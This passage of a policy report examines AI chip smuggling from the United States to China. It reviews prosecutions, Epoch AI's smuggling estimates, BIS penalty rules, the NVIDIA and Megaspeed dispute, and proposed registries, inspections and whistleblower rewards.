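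| What the seller was told | Company-1 would use the servers | Thai companies would use them | Permissible users and destinations | Unclear |
| Documents | False records and leases | Two signed certifications | False end-user documents | Unclear |
| Route to China | Taiwan, then Southeast Asia | Thailand (planned) | Malaysia and Singapore | Malaysia and Thailand |
| Size | $2.5 billion bought, at least $510 million of it diverted in a few weeks | 1,250 servers ordered, none supplied | Over $300 million | 400 A100s shipped |
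| How it came to light | First lead unclear; audits and a federal inspection followed | Unclear; the seller and NVIDIA had questioned the first order | Unclear | Unclear |
| Main charges | Conspiracy to violate export controls, smuggle and defraud the US | Conspiracy to smuggle and violate export controls | Export-control conspiracy, smuggling, money-laundering conspiracy | Conspiracy to export illegally |
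| Status | Sun: guilty plea. Liaw: awaiting trial. Chang and Shao: fugitives (December 2026) | All three charged by complaint (March 2026) | Lui: indicted and arrested (October 2026) | All four arrested and charged (November 2025) |

### Who was deceiving whom

A customer check helps a seller that wants to know the truth, as the California company in the Thai case did. It had a signed certification and a deposit of more than $20 million, but it still asked why a Chinese company was on the emails. The sale stopped because the seller and NVIDIA each compared English's story with information he didn't control. The certification didn't help, since he was apparently willing to sign whatever he was given.

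Super Micro's compliance staff also seem to have wanted the truth, but by the prosecutors' account the people deceiving them included a board member. Someone that senior can vouch for a customer, press for the release of a hold, and tell the customer what to expect in the next audit. Asking Company-1 better questions would have helped only if the answers had reached someone Liaw and Chang couldn't influence. Super Micro has said that the two deceived the company and that its current senior leaders didn't know about the scheme.

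PBS's *Taiwan charges 9 over illegal AI server exports to China* reports that the accused in a Taiwanese prosecution include an NVIDIA manager and two former Super Micro employees. Prosecutors called the NVIDIA manager the "key figure" who authorised the release of the chips. Seventy-four servers reached China, 50 of them through Indonesia, and another 56 got no further than Taiwan.

In the EarthMade and Tampa cases, prosecutors accuse the resellers themselves. If the allegations against Lui and Raymond are true, requiring them to check their customers would have been useless, because they already knew where the chips were going and a dishonest reseller can falsify a customer questionnaire as easily as a shipping document.

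The reseller EarthMade also had to buy its servers from someone, and that supplier may have been deceived. A check by the supplier could have worked, but checking EarthMade alone might not have been enough, because it was a real computer company with a California address and an obvious reason to buy servers. The supplier would have had to contact the end users named in the documents and ask whether they were expecting the machines.

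A customer check can therefore stop a diversion only when an honest seller is dealing with a dishonest buyer. An insider can get around the check, and a complicit reseller can fake it. In either case the government would need another source of information, such as an inspection after delivery, though the dummy servers show that inspectors can be deceived too.

### What the sellers could have seen

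Much of the evidence in an indictment did not exist when the seller had to decide, or was on somebody's phone where the seller could not see it. Prosecutors have since put years of messages and payments in order, which can make it seem that the seller should have known. The table separates what someone could have noticed before delivery from what emerged later. Several of the early signs match BIS's red flags.

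| Case | Visible before delivery | Visible only later |
|---|---|---|
| Super Micro | Company-1 kept ordering more than it had room for | Dummy servers, moved stickers, unmarked boxes, encrypted messages |
| Zheng, Kelly and English | A China-based company on the emails, nobody from the Thai buyer, an end user NVIDIA couldn't verify | Texts about faked company details and prices in China |
| EarthMade | To EarthMade: shipping companies paying for servers. To its suppliers: perhaps only end users who might not confirm the order | The onward shipments to China |
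| Tampa | A buyer with no evident use for AI chips | The route through Malaysia and Thailand |

Company-1 "did not have the capacity to store or use" what it was buying, according to a passage of the indictment that Epoch AI quotes. This was the strongest early sign of diversion in the Super Micro case. The false leases suggest that the group expected someone to ask about Company-1's capacity. A seller who called the landlords, instead of accepting the leases, might have uncovered the scheme before the largest shipments.

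English would also have found a question about the servers' power supply awkward. If each of his 600 restricted servers drew as much as a DGX H100, together they would have needed about 6 megawatts, not counting cooling. Few buildings in Thailand could have supplied that in early 2024, and the operator of any of them would have known whether such a customer was about to move in.

The Tampa case may have had the most obvious red flag. Epoch AI lists a case involving the same number of A100s, 400, under the name "Janford Realtor". An honest seller would presumably ask why an estate agency wanted that many AI chips, but the name would not have stopped the sale if the person who saw it was part of the scheme.

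From what is public, EarthMade's suppliers had fewer warning signs. They may have seen a plausible reseller with its paperwork in order. Its growing orders might have attracted attention, but growth is normal for a reseller in a booming market, and if EarthMade bought from several suppliers, each would have seen only part of the total.

### Epoch AI's estimate of smuggling worldwide

The criminal cases cover only detected smuggling. Epoch AI estimates that between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents of computing power had been smuggled into China by the end of 2025, with a median of 660,000. It sees a 90% chance that the true figure lies in that range. An H100-equivalent is the computing power of one H100 on 8-bit numbers, so a B200 counts as more than two. The median would be roughly a third of all the AI computing power in China.

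Epoch AI combined two separate estimates. The first starts with chips leaving the legitimate trade. Epoch AI collected allegations from indictments and journalism covering about 282,000 H100-equivalents. It reduced this figure to account for false allegations and chips that never arrived, then scaled it up to account for undetected smuggling. For example, if investigators and journalists find a quarter of all diverted chips, the true total is four times the number they find.

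The second estimate starts with the grey market inside China. It multiplies the number of vendors by the number of chips each sells in a year, then adds an allowance for chips that bypass the vendors. For 2024, Epoch AI assumed there were 38 to 150 vendors and generally assumed that each sold 204 to 12,000 chips a year.

None of these inputs is known precisely, so Epoch AI ran the calculation many times with values drawn at random from plausible ranges, a method called Monte Carlo simulation.

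| Estimate, H100-equivalents | Median | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| From diversion cases | 530,000 | 180,000 to 1.6 million |
| From resale in China | 700,000 | 230,000 to 2.3 million |
| Combined | 660,000 | 290,000 to 1.6 million |

The detection rate is the weakest input. Epoch AI's main text gives a range of 10% to 80%, while a footnote gives 10% to 60%. Each known smuggled chip implies a total of ten at a 10% rate, but only 1.25 at 80%. Nobody has measured the rate for chip smuggling, so Epoch AI drew partly on figures for tax evasion (25%) and corporate fraud (33%). A different choice of comparisons could easily double or halve the estimate, though these may be reasonable.

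The first estimate also depends heavily on two companies. The Super Micro case accounts for 141,000 of the 282,000 H100-equivalents and Megaspeed for 111,000, together 89% of the total. For Megaspeed, the evidence was a gap between the roughly 136,000 chips the company had imported and the about 86,000 that NVIDIA counted at Megaspeed's sites. The missing chips might be in China or in a warehouse elsewhere, so Epoch AI let the number diverted vary from zero to 50,000. It also let the diverted share of the Super Micro servers vary from half to all.

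Epoch AI's April 2026 estimate treated the two cases as separate, noting that Megaspeed reportedly bought from other suppliers. The December indictment connects Megaspeed with Super Micro's servers. The two largest items in Epoch AI's list may therefore overlap, although the indictment doesn't prove that any chip was counted twice.

The agreement between the two estimates is somewhat reassuring, since one starts outside China and the other inside. But they aren't fully independent, because some cases appear in both. The vendor figures for 2024 follow an earlier study by the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, so that study's similar result adds little confirmation. Averaging the two estimates also gives a narrower interval than either one alone, which is justified only to the extent that their errors are unrelated.

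The estimate covers chips that physically entered China, so it leaves out computing power that Chinese companies rent abroad.

### How much came from purchases inside the United States

Epoch AI did not estimate what share of smuggled chips came from domestic sales, so its figure of 660,000 does not measure diversion from the US market. The cases allow a rough count of the chips that can be traced to US sales so far.

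Super Micro's servers do not belong in that count. An American company sold them and assembled many of them in the United States, but the buyer was in Southeast Asia and took delivery there, so a stricter rule on domestic sales would not have applied. Megaspeed's missing chips do not belong either, because the company is in Singapore. The Thai orders failed, and Epoch AI leaves out attempts known to have failed.

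Three smaller cases in Epoch AI's list involve American companies: the Tampa case and those of Hao Global of Texas and ALX Solutions of California. The list predates the EarthMade indictment, so the number of chips in that case has to be estimated. At the price Lui allegedly paid for his 27 servers, $300 million would buy about 1,070 servers, or roughly 8,500 chips if each server held eight.

| Purchases by US companies | Chips | H100-equivalents |
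|---|---|---|
| Tampa | 400 A100s | 126 |
| ALX Solutions | about 1,600 H100s | about 1,600 |
| Hao Global | 1,776 H100s | 1,776 |
| EarthMade (rough estimate) | about 8,500 | about 8,500 |
| Total | about 12,300 | about 12,000 |

The domestic cases make up about 1% of the computing power in Epoch AI's list without EarthMade and about 4% with it. The 12,000 figure is a little under 2% of the median estimate of all smuggling, but that comparison is unfair because the figure counts only detected domestic purchases, while the estimate covers detected and undetected smuggling everywhere.

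The 4% could be too high or too low. It is based on the assumptions that EarthMade's servers had chips about as powerful as the H100, that all of them reached China, and that its suppliers delivered them to an American address. The $160 million scheme that used American warehouses could add about 4,500 chips if the price per chip was the same and none of them are already in the table. Another 9,200 H100-equivalents in Epoch AI's list come from accounts of individual brokers and sellers that give no place of purchase. Counting all of these as domestic would bring the share to about 9%.

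Domestic buyers' share of undetected cases could be quite different. American prosecutors can arrest a reseller in California more easily than one in Kuala Lumpur, so domestic buyers may be over-represented in the known cases. But they may also be under-represented, because a domestic sale creates no customs record and a smuggler who buys a few servers at a time from several distributors may never attract an audit.

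## How regulators judge whether a seller did enough

When AI chips turn up in China, investigators can use serial numbers and invoices to identify the companies that sold them. BIS can punish a seller for being careless only if it shows that the seller broke a rule. For a domestic sale, that rule is usually General Prohibition Ten, so BIS needs evidence of what the seller's staff knew, or deliberately avoided finding out, when they made the sale.

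Suppose the seller in the earlier example delivered all 128 servers to the Ohio site, which could power fewer than 50, and federal agents later found them in Shenzhen. The data centre's attestation and the invoice would prove that the seller had both numbers, but not that anyone had concluded the servers were going abroad, because the building might have been about to get more power.

An email from an engineer saying that the site can't run all the servers and the customer won't say where the rest are going would be much better evidence. A reply telling the engineer to stop asking would be better still. But if the seller had called the data centre's operator, and the operator had lied about a new power supply, BIS would have a weak case even though the chips ended up in the same place.

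The law firm Hughes Hubbard (2025) expects BIS to rely on the "high probability" part of the knowledge standard, and sees the May 2025 guidance on red flags as groundwork for cases on that basis. It also calls a company's decisions about how much to check "inherently subjective", so a seller may have to defend a judgement that looked reasonable at the time.

### Civil and criminal cases

BIS brings civil cases, and an administrative law judge hears those that do not settle. BIS can also refer a case to the Justice Department for prosecution, and a company can face both. The cases differ mainly in the state of mind the government has to prove. An exporter that ships without a required licence can owe a civil penalty for an honest mistake. A domestic seller accused under General Prohibition Ten must have had knowledge, and a criminal conviction requires wilfulness, which roughly means knowing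 that the conduct was illegal.

BIS's *Penalties* gives the current maximums:

| | Civil case | Criminal case |
|---|---|---|
| Fine per violation | $374,474 or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is greater | $1 million |
| Prison | None | Up to 20 years |
| Loss of export privileges | BIS can order it | Commerce can order it for up to 10 years from conviction |

The $374,474 figure dates from January 2025, and eCFR's *Adjustments for inflation to civil monetary penalties* still listed it in August 2026. The government normally raises it every year, but according to Baker McKenzie's *US inflation adjustment for federal civil monetary penalties nixed for 2026*, the government shutdown stopped officials from publishing the October 2025 price data needed to calculate the 2026 increase.

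The fixed amount hardly matters for AI chips, because twice the transaction value exceeds it for any sale above $187,237. The reseller EarthMade allegedly paid about $281,000 for a single server. At that price, the 128 servers would cost about $36 million, and the maximum civil penalty would be about $72 million. A civil fine is therefore a greater threat to a company than the criminal fine in the table, although prison is the main risk for its employees.

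A large server maker could probably survive a $72 million fine, but it might not survive losing its export privileges, because its suppliers and shippers would also have to stop taking part in its exports. To prevent an imminent or ongoing violation, BIS can suspend those privileges for up to 180 days through a temporary denial order, without hearing from the company first.

### BIS's penalty guidelines

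BIS publishes guidelines for settling civil cases, which BIS (2024) last revised in September 2024. The starting point depends on whether the case is "egregious" and whether the company disclosed the violation voluntarily. If BIS treated the 128 servers as one transaction, the base penalty would be:

| | Seller disclosed the violation | BIS found out another way |
|---|---|---|
| Not egregious | Up to half the transaction value: $18 million | Up to the transaction value: $36 million |
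| Egregious | Up to half the legal maximum: $36 million | Up to the legal maximum: $72 million |

BIS then has discretion to raise or lower the penalty for aggravating and mitigating factors, with no fixed percentages. When it decides whether a case is egregious, it gives most weight to whether the seller acted wilfully or recklessly, whether the seller was aware of the conduct, and how much the conduct harmed the purposes of the controls. Sending AI chips to China would count as serious harm whatever the seller intended, so a seller would probably focus its defence on what it knew.

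Carelessness matters more in setting a penalty than in establishing a violation. BIS asks whether the company should have known, using "reasonable due diligence", that the conduct "would or might take place", which is a much lower standard than awareness of a high probability. But BIS says the guidelines do not change the definition of knowledge. A poor customer file can therefore increase the penalty for an exporter that has already broken the rules, but it does not by itself mean that a domestic seller has violated General Prohibition Ten.

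Under its guidelines on self-blinding, BIS also asks whether a company set up a business arrangement to shield itself from knowledge or for legitimate reasons that happened to make knowledge difficult. Most chip companies that use distributors could give a legitimate reason, such as reaching small customers. A company that routes one awkward customer through a reseller would have more trouble giving one. The two arrangements might look the same on paper, so BIS would want the company's emails from when it set up the arrangement.

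A compliance programme can count for or against a company. BIS looks at whether the programme existed at the time, fitted the company's risks and uncovered the problem, and at what the company did next. If the compliance team put a suspicious order on hold and the hold worked, that would be good evidence for the company. If a director got the hold lifted, as prosecutors allege happened at Super Micro, the same hold would help show that management had been warned.

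A company that finds its own violation has a strong incentive to report it. Disclosure halves the base penalty, and BIS treats a deliberate decision not to disclose a significant violation as an aggravating factor. A domestic seller that learns its chips are in China may have no violation to disclose, because it did not know at the time of the sale that they would go there. It can still report the buyer. If the tip leads to action against others, BIS gives the seller credit for it if the seller later faces a penalty.

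Many cases end without a fine. BIS says that simple negligence and good-faith misreadings of the rules often lead to a warning letter or no action. It can also require training and suspend a denial order on conditions, but it reserves these measures for cases that did not seriously harm national security. Large-scale diversion of AI chips would be unlikely to qualify.

It is hard to say how BIS applies any of this to AI chips, because the published accounts of the prosecutions described earlier include no BIS penalty on a seller of AI chips. The Department of Commerce and Department of Justice (2026) said in a joint statement on 16 November that export-control penalties had risen eighteenfold compared with the Biden administration. That comparison covers every kind of export case, and the departments gave no dollar amounts and named no chip seller that had paid a penalty. They also said that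 17 people had been charged in six chip-smuggling investigations.

### NVIDIA and Megaspeed

The most prominent dispute over what a seller should have known concerns Megaspeed, the Singapore company that rents out computing power. Its purchases were not domestic sales, but the arguments about knowledge are much the same. Megaspeed reportedly bought $4.6 billion to $4.8 billion of NVIDIA hardware from 2023 onwards (EconoTimes, *Nvidia Placed Megaspeed on No-Sales List After Records Request*, 2026). Journalists and officials suspect that some of the hardware went to China.

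The two departments' statement gives this sequence:

- 2024: Commerce notices suspicious activity and opens an investigation.
- May 2025: its investigators ask NVIDIA for records of direct and indirect sales to Megaspeed.
- June 2025: NVIDIA puts Megaspeed on its "no sell" list. BIS agents and Singaporean officers inspect Megaspeed and interview its chief executive.
- Afterwards: the Justice Department takes the lead in a criminal investigation.

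In November 2026, 17 months after the inspection, Commerce added Megaspeed and six affiliates to the Entity List (Stanciuc, 2026, *US blacklists Megaspeed*). Public Trust Tracker's *Commerce Department's Megaspeed export-control inquiry and its transfer to the Justice Department* (2026) found no public charges as of 1 December. An indictment a week later mentioned Megaspeed, but the company was not a defendant.

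Megaspeed apparently imported $787 million of NVIDIA chips after NVIDIA cut it off in 2025, according to a Bloomberg investigation cited in *Megaspeed imported $787m of Nvidia chips after the 2025 ban* (Stanciuc, 2026). Megaspeed could have bought the chips from a server maker or a broker, or received earlier orders late, so the imports do not prove that NVIDIA broke its own ban. Whether NVIDIA knew about the shipments would matter a great deal, because by then it had its own doubts about Megaspeed.

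The reason Commerce's investigation slowed down is also disputed. Public Trust Tracker summarises a New York Times report on the case in *Commerce halted its Megaspeed probe after Nvidia's lawyer stepped in* (Stanciuc, 2026). According to that summary, unnamed officials said NVIDIA's general counsel contacted the investigators in August 2025, citing permission from Jeffrey Kessler, the Commerce under secretary. The staff declined a meeting, and Kessler told them to handle the case "strictly by the book". Commerce later paused its work at the Justice Department's request.

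The sequence might suggest that NVIDIA's lawyer got the investigation stopped, but a civil agency may also step back to avoid interfering with prosecutors. The departments' statement does not mention the lawyer. They published it to rebut press reports, so it is not a neutral account either.

According to *NVIDIA's Smuggling Problem Is Getting Worse* (Dent, 2026), US officials have also reportedly highlighted gaps in NVIDIA's due diligence. The joint statement does not criticise NVIDIA's checks. Without knowing which checks officials found lacking, and when, one can't tell whether NVIDIA missed a red flag or merely did less than officials wanted.

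### Huang's testimony

Jensen Huang answered questions about Megaspeed before the Senate Banking Committee on 3 December 2026. In his written testimony, *Statement of Jensen Huang* (2026), he said he believed that NVIDIA had not supplied restricted chips to any "customer" that it thought was sending chips on to China, or was going to. He added that he had not believed Megaspeed was doing so.

If true, this helps NVIDIA but does not settle the legal question. A company can be aware of a high probability of diversion without being convinced it is happening. The word "customer" might not cover a company that bought NVIDIA's chips through a server maker. Huang was also speaking about his own belief, but BIS may treat what an engineer or account manager learned as NVIDIA's knowledge.

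When Senator Mike Rounds asked why NVIDIA had stopped selling to Megaspeed, Jensen Huang said that during inspections of Megaspeed's data centres NVIDIA got the impression that "they did not want us to look at some of the boxes" (Mollman, 2026, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*). A customer that hides boxes from an inspector has raised an obvious red flag. NVIDIA reacted promptly if this first happened in June 2025, but if it happened months earlier, NVIDIA would have to explain any sales in between.

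The other important date is May 2025, when the government requested records from NVIDIA. Huang said publicly that month that there was no evidence of chip diversion. Senator Elizabeth Warren accused him of lying, and he denied lying. The request is not evidence that chips have gone to China, but after receiving it NVIDIA could no longer treat Megaspeed as an ordinary customer.

*‘Troubling and potentially telling’* (Gioino, 2026) reports that a Republican senator has demanded the letters Commerce sent, which would show what it told NVIDIA. Those letters could be better evidence than anything said at the hearing.

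Senate Banking Committee chairman Tim Scott promised to find out "who knew what and when they knew it" and said he would demand that NVIDIA preserve its records (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*). The committee also authorised a subpoena for Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick if he does not appear voluntarily on 17 December (Mollman and Feldman, 2026, *Jensen Huang hearing*).

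### Did the law require NVIDIA to know its buyers?

The day after the hearing, Geraghty (2026) argued in *Why Nvidia Had to Know Who Was Buying Its Chips* that Nvidia was required to know its buyers. He wrote that the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 let the Commerce Department shape know-your-customer rules, and that companies must ask questions, verify information and avoid suspicious deals.

The best argument for his view comes from the licensing rules. An exporter can't tell whether it needs a licence without identifying the recipient and its ultimate parent, and it is liable if it gets this wrong. An uncertain end user is also a red flag. NVIDIA had more money and expertise for these checks than almost any other seller, and BIS's penalty guidelines take a company's sophistication into account. The buyer's purchases, worth more than $4 billion, were also large enough for NVIDIA to notice.

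NVIDIA's defenders can point to BIS's non-binding guidance, which lets a company rely on a customer's statements if there are no red flags. Knowing who a buyer is also doesn't reveal what it will do with the chips next year. Where a server maker sold and shipped the machines, the licensing duty fell first on that company. NVIDIA also did more than accept Megaspeed's word. It inspected the data centres and stopped selling when it had doubts.

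Geraghty's claim is too broad as a statement of the law. Commerce has the authority to write a customer-check rule, but it has not written one that covers every sale, so the claim is wrong about an ordinary sale in Texas. It is close to right about exporters, and it would be right about Megaspeed if NVIDIA had unresolved red flags before June 2025.

### What NVIDIA has changed

Huang's written testimony lists several changes:

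- a new chief compliance officer
- a new vice president of global intelligence
- a board committee on national security and export controls
- Fleet Intelligence, a technology meant to help detect smuggled chips
- a chief security officer who will report directly to Huang
- stronger physical and cyber security, with more training.

He also promised to share information with the government. If BIS ever found a violation, it would probably count these changes in NVIDIA's favour as a remedial response. But they would do little to defend the compliance programme NVIDIA had while selling to Megaspeed, because BIS judges a programme as it stood at the time.

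Most of the list concerns who is in charge. Huang did not announce that NVIDIA would require distributors to name every end user, or that it would refuse an order until someone had confirmed the site. So a distributor in California might not notice any change in what NVIDIA asks about its customers.

### How the government finds out

BIS can learn about diversion from its own monitoring, companies' disclosures, tips, informants, or records it requests from sellers. It can also require independent audits as part of a settlement, though by then it has already found a problem.

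In an end-use check, officials visit the place where the chips are supposed to be. Checks abroad depend on cooperation between governments, which can be uneven. Singaporean officers joined the inspection of Megaspeed, but Singapore says it received "limited information or assistance" after asking the United States for help in September 2025, according to Public Trust Tracker.

A check in Ohio would be simpler because no foreign government is involved. But BIS would first need to know that the servers were supposed to be there, and sellers do not routinely report that, so BIS would probably have to start with a tip or a seller's records.

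The government has limited money for this work. Jack Burnham, an analyst at the Washington think tank Foundation for Defense of Democracies, puts federal spending on policing export controls at $122 million in 2025, in CyberScoop's *We’re only seeing the tip of the chip-smuggling iceberg*. That is about 5% of what one Southeast Asian company allegedly spent on servers in the Super Micro case. The figure is his total for federal enforcement, not an official figure for BIS's enforcement budget. Burnham also says there are too few agents but gives no number.

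### Paying for tips

Whistleblowers could be especially useful when a seller's own managers or staff are involved, because colleagues may see what an outside inspector would miss. The Stop Stealing Our Chips Act would pay them.

A House committee approved an amended version of the House bill by 43 votes to 1 on 22 April 2026, according to FastDemocracy's *Stop Stealing our Chips Act* (2025). The Senate sponsor, Mike Rounds, had a replacement text put forward on 20 May (U.S. Senate, *Stop Stealing our Chips Act*, 2026). The Senate then passed the bill unanimously and sent it to the House, according to *Rounds Legislation to Prevent Smuggling of American Semiconductors into China* (Office of Senator Mike Rounds). If the House does not pass the bill before this Congress ends in early January 2027, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

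PolicyRisk's *Stop Stealing our Chips Act* summarises the House bill as introduced. A person whose original information led to a collected fine of more than $1 million would receive 10% to 30% of it, or $3.6 million to $10.8 million on a $36 million fine. Non-U.S. citizens could also claim, which matters when the witnesses are in Taiwan or Malaysia. The bill would also let employees sue employers that retaliated against them.

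The reward depends on the government collecting the money. A tip about a large American server maker could earn an employee a large reward, but one about a shell company with no money might earn nothing, even if it stopped more chips from reaching China. The bill could also make companies report their own violations sooner. A seller that found a violation and hesitated would risk an employee reporting it first, and might then lose the 50% reduction in the base penalty for voluntary disclosure.

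## Tracking chips after the first sale

BIS receives a tip only if somebody notices a diversion and decides to report it. The government could instead routinely collect information on who buys, holds and resells AI chips inside the country, and check some of it, which is called domestic market surveillance. There is almost no such surveillance now, because BIS requires reports on some exports but not on domestic sales.

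The table sets out what such a system could consist of, roughly from the least intrusive measure to the most.

| Measure | Who would do it | What BIS would receive |
|---|---|---|
| Reports of large sales | Seller | Buyer, ultimate parent, number of chips, delivery address |
| Reports of suspicious orders | Seller | Orders it refused or could not explain, with the reason |
| Notice of resale | Owner who sells the chips on | New owner, new address, serial numbers |
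| Chip registry | Chip designer first, then each owner | Current owner and location of every chip |
| Monitoring of second-hand listings | BIS or a contractor | Advertisements, and serial numbers where it can get them |
| Inspections | BIS or an approved auditor | Whether selected chips are where the records place them |
| Location checks | Owner or chip designer | A timed reply from each chip |

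Monitoring advertisements is much more useful once there is a registry to compare the serial numbers with, which is why it appears this far down even though it requires no action from owners.

### Reports from sellers

Reports of large sales would let BIS add up orders that no single seller can see together. If the Ohio buyer with 500 kilowatts of power ordered 36 servers from each of three distributors, the site could power any one order but not all 108 servers. If all three distributors reported the delivery address, BIS could find the problem with one search.

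A smuggler would try to stay below the reporting threshold. Lui allegedly ordered 27 servers in one transaction. At eight chips per server, that order would have contained 216 chips, too few to reach a threshold of 256 chips per order. A threshold based on a buyer's total over a year would work better, but a seller can't calculate that total if the buyer also uses other suppliers. BIS would therefore have to collect reports of sales well below the size it is concerned about, and it would still need to work out which companies were the same buyer under different names.

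Reports of suspicious orders would help when a buyer fails one seller's checks and tries another. If English had taken his second Thai order to a new seller, that seller would have had no way of knowing about his first one. Sellers today also have no way of knowing about a domestic buyer's earlier orders with other sellers.

Like customer checks, these reports depend on the seller's honesty. Even honest sellers might report too much, since reporting every start-up with no history takes less work than investigating each one. BIS would then receive many reports about companies such as medical-imaging start-ups, and it would still have few agents to read them.

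### Notice of resale and a chip registry

Sellers' reports would usually stop at the first buyer. Suppose the start-up in Virginia closes and sells its four servers to a broker in Nevada. Under a resale rule, the start-up would send BIS the broker's name, the new address and the serial numbers. It makes sense to put this duty on the company giving up the servers because it has a reason to comply. Until it files the notice, BIS will direct any questions about the servers' location to that company.

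A smuggler could ignore the rule and claim still to have the chips, or file a notice naming a shell company that soon disappears. The notice alone would not expose either deception, but it would give an inspector a name and an address to start from. The rule would also have to cover leases, bankruptcies and takeovers, since someone who buys a start-up gains control of its servers without a sale of the servers themselves.

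A chip registry would combine this information in one record per chip. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), the think tank behind the earlier smuggling estimate, suggested one for exported chips in *Preventing AI Chip Smuggling to China* (2023). Owners would have to report when they resold, destroyed or lost a chip. Starting a registry in the United States would not be especially difficult, because server makers usually have the serial numbers already.

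With a domestic registry, investigators who found a server in Shenzhen could go straight to its last recorded owner in the United States. BIS could also look for contradictions, such as two companies claiming the same chip or a repair request from someone who is not the recorded owner. Repair requests may be especially useful, because a company that smuggles a $281,000 server will want it fixed if it breaks.

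A registry limited to exports would be less helpful in these cases because it would not include a chip that someone bought in Texas and smuggled out. If the chip turned up in China, its absence from the registry would be a strong sign that someone had exported it illegally, but BIS would still have to trace it through the invoices of each company that had handled it.

Even a complete registry would contain only what owners had reported. A buyer could register 1,024 chips as located in Ohio and keep confirming that entry for years after sending half of them to China.

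### Second-hand listings

Chips also become visible when someone tries to sell them. CNAS's *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025) found 132 listings for export-controlled chips on three Chinese online marketplaces. Among listings that gave a quantity, those for servers averaged about 1,200 chips and those for cards about 400. The listings implied a total of around 100,000 H100s as of December 2024, although CNAS called the data patchy and probably unreliable. Several vendors may have advertised the same stock, or stock they only hoped to get.

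BIS could monitor American auction sites and brokers in the same way. It would look for servers on sale in one state while their recorded owner says they are running in another, or for brokers offering many more chips than anyone has reported selling to them. Such monitoring might matter most when large data centres upgrade and sell thousands of older but still controlled chips at once.

Sellers can blur the serial numbers in photographs of their chips, and large sales may never be advertised online. An agent posing as a customer could ask for the serial numbers, but a careful smuggler would sell to people they already know.

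### Inspecting a sample

An inspector can test whether the records are true without looking at every chip. Suppose the Ohio buyer eventually receives all 1,024 chips and 5% of them, about 51, then go missing. The inspector picks 60 serial numbers at random and asks to see those chips. Each has a 95% chance of being there, so the chance that all 60 are there is 0.95 multiplied by itself 60 times:

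0.95^60 = 0.046

The inspector therefore has about a 95% chance of finding at least one missing chip. The true figure for this site is nearer 96%, because the inspector will not pick the same chip twice. The result depends heavily on the share of chips missing but hardly at all on the size of the site, so checking 60 chips would be enough for a data centre with 100,000.

| Share missing | Chance that a sample of 60 finds one | Sample needed for a 95% chance |
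|---|---|---|
| 10% | 99.8% | 29 |
| 5% | 95% | 59 |
| 2% | 70% | 149 |
| 1% | 45% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 6% | 2,995 |

These figures assume a large site. At a small one, the inspector may have to check nearly every chip. If one chip out of 1,024 is missing (about 0.1%), the inspector would have to check 973 for a 95% chance of noticing. More chips can go missing undetected at a large data centre. If 1,000 out of 100,000 were missing (1%), an inspector who checked 60 would fail to notice more often than not.

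The calculation works only if the inspector chooses the sample. A buyer who chooses it can show some of the 973 genuine chips and never pick one of the missing 51. Saying that a hall is closed has much the same effect. Advance notice also gives the buyer time to borrow chips from another site. The inspector should arrive at short notice with the list and visit all of the buyer's sites on the same day.

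Inspectors can also weaken the sample by checking whole servers to save time. Chips come in servers of eight, and smugglers generally take the whole server, so reading all 64 chips in eight servers is closer to eight independent checks than to 64. If 5% of the servers are missing, the chance of detecting that any are missing falls to about 34%. Picking 60 chips separately from the full list would keep the chance at 95%, but inspectors would have to visit many more racks.

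Replica servers like those at Company-1 would also make the test less reliable. If replicas replaced the missing 5% and each had a 50% chance of fooling the inspector, an inspector checking a sample of 60 would detect at least one replica about 78% of the time. The inspector can improve these odds by having the servers switched on and reading the identifiers electronically.

A chip may be missing because it broke and was sent for repair. CNAS estimated in 2023 that about 5% of A100s in heavy use fail each year. If a company sent its broken chips away for repair and kept no record, an inspector who sampled 60 chips after a year would find about three missing, the same as if the company had smuggled 5% of its stock. The inspector could sensibly ask for the repair receipts and, if there are none, count every chip.

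### What CNAS proposed for abroad, and what would work at home

CNAS designed its 2023 inspection programme for exported chips so that BIS could find out whether anyone was smuggling them on a large scale anywhere in the world. Every two weeks, BIS would pick chips at random from the registry and tell their owners to submit them at short notice. In the cheapest version, owners would post each chip to the nearest of about 30 US commercial offices abroad. Staff there would check the identifier, look for tampering, confirm where the parcel had come from, and return the chip within a day or two.

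The deadline would be too short for an owner to bring a chip back from China. If the chip did not arrive, BIS could investigate its current and previous owners, visit the site, or issue a temporary denial order to stop further purchases.

CNAS calculated the number of inspections from the total stock of chips (S), the number of smuggled chips it wanted to be able to detect (N), and the confidence it wanted (p):

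inspections = ln(1 − p) / ln(1 − N/S)

If 10,000 out of 1 million chips have been smuggled, inspecting 229 chips chosen at random gives about a 90% chance of selecting at least one of the smuggled ones. Doing this every six months takes about 460 inspections a year. If 10,000 out of 10 million chips have been smuggled, it takes about ten times as many inspections, because the smuggled chips are a smaller share of the total.

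Most of the known domestic cases involved fewer than 10,000 chips. With the same stock of 1 million chips, 229 random inspections would have an 86% chance of including at least one of the roughly 8,500 chips in the EarthMade case, but only a 9% chance of including one of the 400 A100s in the Tampa case. If the registry held 5 million chips, the chance of including a Tampa chip would fall to 2%. A random national sample would therefore be a poor way to find small smugglers, though it would show whether there was a large problem.

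CNAS suggested inspecting risky purchasers more often and trusted cloud companies less often. It also suggested exempting purchases of eight chips or fewer, as long as those remained a small part of the market. Inside the United States, buyers could exploit that exemption by buying one eight-chip server at a time under different names, unless BIS could link the purchases.

In 2023, CNAS researchers guessed that hundreds of chips, or perhaps a few thousand, would be smuggled into China that year. By 2025, their median estimate for 2024 was 140,000. Their new recommendations put more weight on the chip companies and on using software to check where chips are.

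| CNAS proposal | Intended for | Would it work at home? |
|---|---|---|
| Registry (2023) | Exported chips | Yes, with a new duty to report |
| Random inspections (2023) | Exported chips | Yes, and more easily than abroad |
| Licences for large exports, with conditions such as a site visit (2023) | Foreign buyers | There is no licence, but sellers could put the conditions in contracts |
| End-user checks by Southeast Asian governments (2023) | Foreign buyers | No |
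| Stricter customer checks by chip companies and their distributors, with reports to BIS (2025) | Not limited to foreign buyers | Yes |
| Notice of exports, reexports and ownership transfers (2025) | Chips outside the United States | The notice of ownership transfers would |
| Software that lets an owner prove a chip is not in China (2025) | Owners outside the United States | Yes |
| Intelligence on smugglers, shared with BIS and industry (2025) | Mainly foreign networks | Yes, if American distributors also get the leads |
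| Rewards for whistleblowers (2025) | Anyone | Yes |

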